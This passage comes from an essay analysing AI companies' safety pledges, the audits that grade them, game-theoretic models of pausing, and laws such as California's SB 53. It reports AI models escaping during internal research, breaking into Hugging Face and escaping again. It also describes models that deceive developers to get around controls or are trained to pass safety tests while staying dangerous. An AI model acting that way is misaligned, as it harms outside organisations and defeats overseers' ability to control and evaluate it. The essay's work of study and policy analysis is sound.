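| Every indicator counts the same | 25 of 30 = 83% | 25 of 30 = 83% |
| Every commitment counts the same | 6 of 8 = 75% | 7 2/7 of 8 = 91% |
| Protecting weights counts for half, the other seven commitments share the rest | 43% | 95% |

None of these weightings is wrong. Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will steal a model should prefer the last, and someone who thinks the public can't judge a company without good reporting would want a fourth weighting, one that puts Company A ahead.

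Weighting matters most when a company's failures are concentrated in one or two commitments. OpenAI's five failures are spread across four commitments, so weighting every commitment equally would raise its score only from 83 to 85 percent.

### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to conditional warnings, because the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. Each also agreed to publish a policy by 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris.

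Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. Even the companies that had published policies, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, had set vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

The group was assessing written policies, since no signatory had yet announced a model whose risks it could not contain. A company could also meet the deadline while promising little. Meta's framework offered protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

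Still, anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and at least one company plainly broke its promise to do so. Mistral, the leading European developer, had not published one when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline. The verdict on that promise is "absent". Mistral's failure to publish has attracted far less attention than Anthropic's rewrite of its existing framework.

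### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it usually describes a model's safety tests. Google had still not published one by 9 April, and in its statement to Fortune (2025) it did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told the magazine that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and under a G7 code in 2024. Google published a card later in April.

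That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter and argued in a background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that releasing the model in this way was itself a violation.

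Google DeepMind told TIME, "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." It said Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google also confirmed that it had not given the institute access before the release.

Under the Seoul text, companies are to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, so Google did not necessarily breach it by releasing a model before the institute had seen it. But Google did owe the public an explanation, and people who started using the model in March did not have one. Google was late on transparency, and outsiders have only its word that it did enough testing before release.

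Google may have drawn this complaint partly because it usually publishes more than other companies, which makes a missing model card more noticeable. In the 2026 index, it got a B- for sharing information, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Some audits measure how much companies have promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

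Aviation has had decades to develop its rules, and Stelling and colleagues conceded that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. But they also calculated that a company would score 51 percent if it copied the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion, so most companies could more than double their scores without inventing new practices.

They found that most companies weaken their promises by attaching phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies have kept them. Much of the industry therefore falls under "too vague to judge". Their scores cover only what companies wrote, and they warned that what companies do may be better or worse.

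Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined a single document, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, more closely. They used affordance analysis, a method from the study of how objects shape what people do with them. For each passage, they asked whether it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action, and who would take that action.

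They compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it requests testing for some of the risks in three of them but requires no testing. They also pointed out that the chief executive decides on safeguards and may do so without consulting the Safety Advisory Group.

The finding that the framework demands nothing is less informative than it sounds, because no company policy could pass this test, however strict its wording. The method counts something as a demand only if people have no way around it, and Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is only a PDF file. Since they wrote, California's law on safety frameworks has given the framework more force.

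They also conclude that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a medium level of dangerous ability, because OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium ratings. "Allows" would be more accurate, since OpenAI had only stopped rating models at levels where it required nothing extra.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly, on how responsibly they behave overall. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas that range from safety frameworks to the treatment of whistleblowers. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave grades in the areas they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

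Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage, but OpenAI scored 2.28 points and a C+ requires 2.3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C for OpenAI.

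The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet a comparison with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), shows that these changes hardly affected the grades.

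| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |

Anthropic removed its pause clause in February 2026, between the two editions, and its framework grade went up. The grade could have risen because the same rewrite introduced regular risk reports, because the reviewers were not exactly the same people, or because they had become more generous to every company. But a reader who saw only the grades would not know that Anthropic had withdrawn the best-known promise in its framework.

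The index is therefore a poor measure of follow-through, which the institute did not design it to measure. A company that makes a strict promise and drops it can still outrank one that never promised anything. The written findings are more useful than the grades because they identify the promises that changed.

### Auditors with a cause

Campaign groups did much of this auditing. The Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to restrict advanced AI, includes two indicators in its audit that have little to do with keeping promises. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to do either. These two indicators have a limited effect on the grades, because there are 37 in total and outside experts did the grading.

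ControlAI, another campaign group, published *Artificial Guarantees* in January 2025. It collects inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises by AI companies and their leaders, but gives no scores. ControlAI says the collection shows that "what they say doesn't always match what they do", a modest claim that a single good example would be enough to prove.

The collection is useful for finding statements to check, but not for estimating how often companies break their word. It also mixes inconsistent remarks with broken promises, even though an executive who changes his mind about the danger of AI may not have promised anything.

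A group's motives don't make its evidence wrong, and companies have even stronger motives when they report on themselves. Publishing enough for readers to repeat the work is a more practical safeguard. Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for every score, and Stelling and colleagues published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores. The Future of Life Institute published its evidence but kept its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

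### How the audits compare with the individual cases

In both the audits and the individual cases, companies more often loosened a promise than openly defied it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and Zhu similarly found that companies leave many changes out of their explanations. Vagueness was also a problem in both, and Wang and colleagues identified it as a main reason their two scorers disagreed.

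Sometimes an audit finds a weakness before it causes trouble. In the 2026 index, reviewers complained that companies hardly examined the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI had disclosed that its staff were widely using one of its models before outsiders finished testing it. In the same month that the institute published the index, OpenAI's models escaped during internal research and broke into Hugging Face.

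Anthropic came first in three of these audits and second in the White House study, but it also made the most prominent withdrawal. These findings are consistent, since a company that publishes the most promises gets the most credit for them and has the most to withdraw. Its high rankings are not fully independent of one another, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading.

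The index and the individual record differ more over OpenAI. A reviewer counted it among the companies that had retreated, because its framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. That is a fair reading of the text, but OpenAI still promised to halt, and in August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, it partly kept that promise without using the exception. None of these audits tracked which safeguards a company applied after finding that a model had reached a threshold, so none could have given OpenAI credit for this.

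The institute also lists Anthropic among the companies that reversed earlier bans on military use, a description that fits Google better. Its reviewers credited Anthropic for its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but only as one of many considerations in a B- for "current harms". The index thus gives little weight to Anthropic's refusal to drop those limits, although Anthropic sacrificed more by refusing than any developer did to keep any other promise in the record.

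The same reviewers also criticised Anthropic over Claude's reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept its promise, and the reviewers were objecting to something the promise did not cover. An audit of conduct can consider such harm, whereas a check of whether companies kept their promises would record only that Anthropic had not crossed its red lines.

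## Why promises of caution are hard to keep, and what can bind them

Others besides AI companies loosen their promises before they have to act on them. Economists have studied this kind of behaviour since the 1970s, mostly in governments, and call it time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may not be the best to follow when the time comes, even if everything goes as expected.

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes a government that does not want anyone to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. But people can see that once the houses are up, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build anyway and the government puts in the dams. The announcement may be sincere, but the government has no way to stop itself from building the dams once doing so becomes sensible.

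A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose an AI company promises in 2023 that it will pause if its models reach some dangerous ability. The promise attracts careful researchers and reassures officials, which is worth $500 million to the company. A pause would cost $2 billion, but the company sees only a 10 percent chance of having to pause, so the expected cost is $200 million and the promise is worth making. In 2026 its models reach that ability. The company has already hired the researchers, and the pause now costs the full $2 billion. The company does better to break the promise unless breaking it would cost even more.

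Schelling (1960) had already described a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book about bargaining and deterrence: people can make a promise believable by giving up their freedom to break it. He pointed out that a company's right to be sued, which sounds like a burden, is valuable because it lets others rely on its contracts. The AI companies that published safety policies in 2023 did not clearly give anyone the right to sue them for breaking those policies.

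### Two companies and a pause

Competition makes the problem worse. In an invented example, companies A and B are equally advanced, and each has a model with a dangerous ability. Each must decide whether to pause for six months without seeing what the other is doing. They are competing for $20 billion in profits. If they make the same choice, they get $10 billion each. If only one pauses, it gets $4 billion and its rival gets $16 billion.

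Continuing also risks a serious accident, which would hurt both companies through lawsuits, emergency laws or worse. Each company that continues adds $4 billion to the expected losses of both. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's result first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A continues | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 12 by continuing and 10 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better to continue whatever B does, and the same is true of B, because pausing costs a company 6 in lost business and saves it only 4 in expected accident losses. So both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 10 each if both had paused. Neither company counts the harm its accidents would do to the other or to the public.

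A penalty of more than $2 billion for continuing would change both decisions. With a $3 billion penalty, if B paused, A would get $9 billion by continuing and $10 billion by pausing. If B continued, A would lose $1 billion by continuing and get nothing by pausing, so it would pause either way.

Suppose instead that the companies agree to a verified pause, in which they let inspectors in and each resumes as soon as the inspectors catch the other cheating. If profits and risks build up evenly over the six months, a company that cheats earns at a rate of 12 until the inspectors find out and 2 afterwards. It comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than 80 percent of the pause, or nearly five months. The inspectors can therefore be fairly slow and still deter cheating, although an early gain in AI may compound, which would leave them less time. Each company also has to believe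 that the other will pause in the first place.

With a large enough lead, a company can pause without any agreement. If A is so far ahead that a pause would cost it only 3 in lost business, it still avoids 4 in expected accident losses, so it should pause even if B doesn't.

Much depends on the assumption that pausing saves a company 4. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is in effect that it would prevent few accidents, because a rival would soon build the same model. If pausing saved a company only 1, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion, and only a company with a huge lead would pause by itself.

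The example makes short pauses look harder than they are. OpenAI paused some training in August, and a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) refers to a second pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had escaped again. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. A pause of a few weeks loses little business, and a company that has just had an incident has good reason to expect another. The example applies better to a pause of many months, which no leading developer has tried.

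### Cheap talk and self-set thresholds

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Cheap talk can still be useful when people want the same thing, as when two cyclists call out which side they will pass on. It doesn't help A and B, because B gains if A pauses, whatever B does, and so would announce a pause whether or not it intended to pause.

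The rival chief executives' replies to Dario Amodei's September essay contained no date, number or action, so they committed the executives to almost nothing. Even a written threshold, which looks much firmer, may never be met if the company sets it, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. The company can set the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, as OpenAI arguably did in 2023 when it defined Critical hacking ability as breaking into all software. It can also move the threshold when a model gets close.

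Testing can also let developers avoid their commitments, as Alaga and Schuett explained in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for the research organisation GovAI. A developer can, "intentionally or not", run its tests in a way that keeps its models below the threshold, or train a model to pass them while it remains dangerous. Secret test questions would help, as would long tests in which people take part at several stages. A developer may also release a different version from the one outsiders tested, as happened with GPT-4. Auditors could prevent this by taking a digital fingerprint of the weights and checking it again at release.

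This can happen without bad faith, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's assessors suggests how. It is not inevitable, since OpenAI did declare that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. But OpenAI could satisfy its own condition within weeks. A company whose policy would shut down its main work for years has a much stronger reason to decide that its model falls just short of the threshold.

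### The case for promises that can change

The government in Kydland and Prescott's flood example understood the danger it was dealing with. The people who wrote the first AI safety policies had to set rules for abilities that nobody had seen, using tests that mostly didn't exist, and they got some things wrong. Anthropic later dropped a safety margin that nobody could measure, and OpenAI lowered its threshold for Critical hacking ability.

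A rigid promise can also require the wrong action. A company that has promised to stop all training of a dangerous model cannot train it to refuse dangerous requests. Alaga and Schuett point out that some safety methods also make models more capable, so capabilities may still grow during a pause that allows safety work, but forbidding that work would waste the pause. They also worry that developers might save up better methods during a pause and then apply them all at once, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. They see flexibility as one advantage of voluntary pausing, because people can change what they expect of a company faster than they can amend a contract or a law.

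These are good reasons to let companies revise their promises, but companies would still be bound if revisions took effect only after a delay. Kydland and Prescott suggested delaying new economic rules by two years so that nobody could use them to escape an immediate problem. Two years is far too long in AI, but a company could promise that any loosening will apply only to models it has not yet begun to train, or only six months after it publishes the change. Anthropic gave no such notice when it withdrew its promise to pause.

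There is also an argument for agreeing on conditions early. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that people disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how far AI can automate its own development. A concrete threshold might let them compromise, because a sceptic who thinks AI will never reach it gives up little by agreeing to act if it does. Early agreement can thus take advantage of time inconsistency, but only if something holds the sceptic to the deal later.

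### What the law has enforced

California's SB 53 comes closest to giving someone the right to sue. Companies must publish and follow a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

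A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). In the two-company example, the penalty would have to be at least 2,000 times as large to change either company's decision. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit also takes time, exposes information the company wants to keep secret and damages goodwill. But the fine itself will have little effect on a company's decision about whether to delay a major model.

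SB 53 also lets developers decide what to promise. They set their own thresholds and may change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The public may therefore learn of a loosened promise after it has taken effect. Because the law makes ignoring a promise riskier but still lets companies withdraw one almost as easily as before, it may even encourage them to promise less.

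The first public test was the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars, but no penalty is publicly known.

The Hugging Face hack in July was a more serious case, and the law largely did not cover it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not qualify. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

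In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's definition is narrow, but it would have covered the hack, so OpenAI's own recent conduct might have violated the requirement it was requesting.

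The state still pursued OpenAI. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October that Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks. Bonta sued in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California also has older laws against misleading the public, so a win for Bonta would not necessarily show that SB 53 can hold a company to its framework.

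New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. It concludes that California still needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

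The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could be fined $1.5 billion, close to the penalty that works in the example. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026, so it probably has not yet used it against a frontier developer. But the rules have already led OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation in its published policies again.

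The United States has no comparable federal law. Duball reported that by October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework that President Trump had laid out, and that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and other developers seemed likely to escalate.

### Evaluators and boards

Outside evaluators let each of the two companies in the example see what the other is doing. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body like the one Demis Hassabis had proposed in July, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police one another. That authority can fine brokers or ban them from the business. An AI body with similar powers would constrain developers, whereas one that only published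 test results would have to rely on embarrassing them.

OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to make developers accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rivals, including Chinese companies, test each other's models. His idea might struggle to win support. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, which Alaga and Schuett cite, scrutiny by competitors was among the least popular safety measures, although more respondents supported it than opposed it.

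Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Somebody has to require the company to fix the problems the testers find. So far evaluators have mostly produced information, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report.

Boards have the formal power to order a pause, but neither OpenAI's board nor Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is publicly known to have stopped a release. Anthropic's board presumably approved removing the promise to pause, since the policy required the board to approve changes.

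OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the company rehired him within days. This showed that a board may be unable to enforce a decision that employees and investors reject, although the dispute was not over a safety threshold. Employees and investors could easily reject a long pause too, though staff who are worried about AI might side with the board.

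### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett proposed that a dangerous result at one company should stop work at all of them. Under their scheme, developers test every frontier model for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the result and take the same steps. The first developer contains the model, studies it and improves its safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

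They described four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who enforces it | Closest equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves |
| Contract | The other developers, through agreed penalties | None announced |
| Shared auditor | An auditor who works for all the developers and decides when they stop and resume | Embedded evaluators, who cannot order a pause |
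| Law | A regulator with the power to fine | SB 53, which enforces only what a company has promised |

Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They also thought governments should eventually require pausing by law. They trusted contracts less, because courts can rarely force a company to pause and a rich company might just pay the penalty. To address this, they suggested tying penalties to revenue. Cloud providers could also cut off computing power during a pause, but Google, for example, is both a cloud provider and a frontier developer.

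They conceded that their case rested on plausible reasoning, because nobody had tried the scheme. The voluntary version got something like a trial in the summer of 2026. OpenAI tested Astra, announced that it might be dangerous and restricted some of its own work, which roughly matches the first part of the scheme. Under the scheme, other developers should then have paused work on similar models. Instead, Anthropic responded by saying that its own guardrails prevented such behaviour. Anthropic had not promised to join a pause, so it broke no commitment, but public pressure alone did not produce a coordinated pause.

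Companies could misuse even a binding scheme. One that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and the leader might want one to protect its position. Whoever runs the tests would therefore need to explain how they reached their results, and the threshold would have to be high enough that pauses were rare.

Fist and Khan propose a narrower approach that would reduce what a company loses by pausing. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm, then encourage companies to move people and computing power from that research to safety work and to uses of AI in other fields. A company could still earn money from those uses, so in the example it would lose less than 6 by holding back.

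### Antitrust law, China and trust

A firm agreement among competitors to pause could be illegal. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune, they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer says "private self-serving agreements" should not control AI safety.

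The companies' best defence against an antitrust claim may be that they said so little. Their posts specify no action, so it is hard to find an agreement in them, and the models released since then do not suggest that one took effect. A signed contract with dates and penalties would be far more credible, but also far easier to challenge in court. Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts may not excuse an anticompetitive agreement even if it serves the public. They suggested that each company make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor relay any warnings. Amodei instead asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. A long joint pause would probably need one of these arrangements.

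China is harder to bring into any such scheme. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the danger of China catching up during a pause. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building large language models. The last reason now looks weak. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that by September 2026 Chinese start-ups had made most of the best open models, and some American companies were using them to save money. If American laboratories slowed down, the government might feel it had to restrict those models too, which would anger the businesses that use them.

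Fist and Khan recommend extending America's lead so that the government has more time to manage the risks. This fits the example, in which a large lead makes a pause feasible. A reader of their essay objected that extending the lead would presumably mean speeding up the work they want to be able to slow. The objection is strong if the lead has to come from faster research, but weaker if it comes from export controls or better protection against theft. Fist and Khan also want investment in technology to verify what developers in other countries are doing, which would help more if the lead turned out to be small.

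Many of the people whose support the companies would need also distrust them. Olson describes how the unity of 12 September quickly broke down. Anthropic was warning that its technology might destroy humanity while it prepared to raise a reported $100 billion from investors. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere but said his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

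Most of these critics are investors, executives or officials, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Some, such as Jensen Huang, have interests of their own. He favours open models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that run them. But the critics' suspicion makes it harder to bind companies to their promises. People discount a voluntary promise because it is easy to break, and when the company asks for a law that would make it harder to break, they suspect that the law is meant to hurt its competitors.

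The distrust extends to the evaluators. Olson reports that sceptics object to METR judging Anthropic because the two have financial and personal ties, and that some safety organisations employ former laboratory staff or accept free use of the laboratories' models. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work, which counts in its favour, but a competitor could still reasonably want a different inspector. Several people with connections in Washington told Axios they were thinking of starting their own evaluators. These new evaluators may struggle to stay separate from the industry, because few people understand frontier models well and the companies keep hiring them. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.
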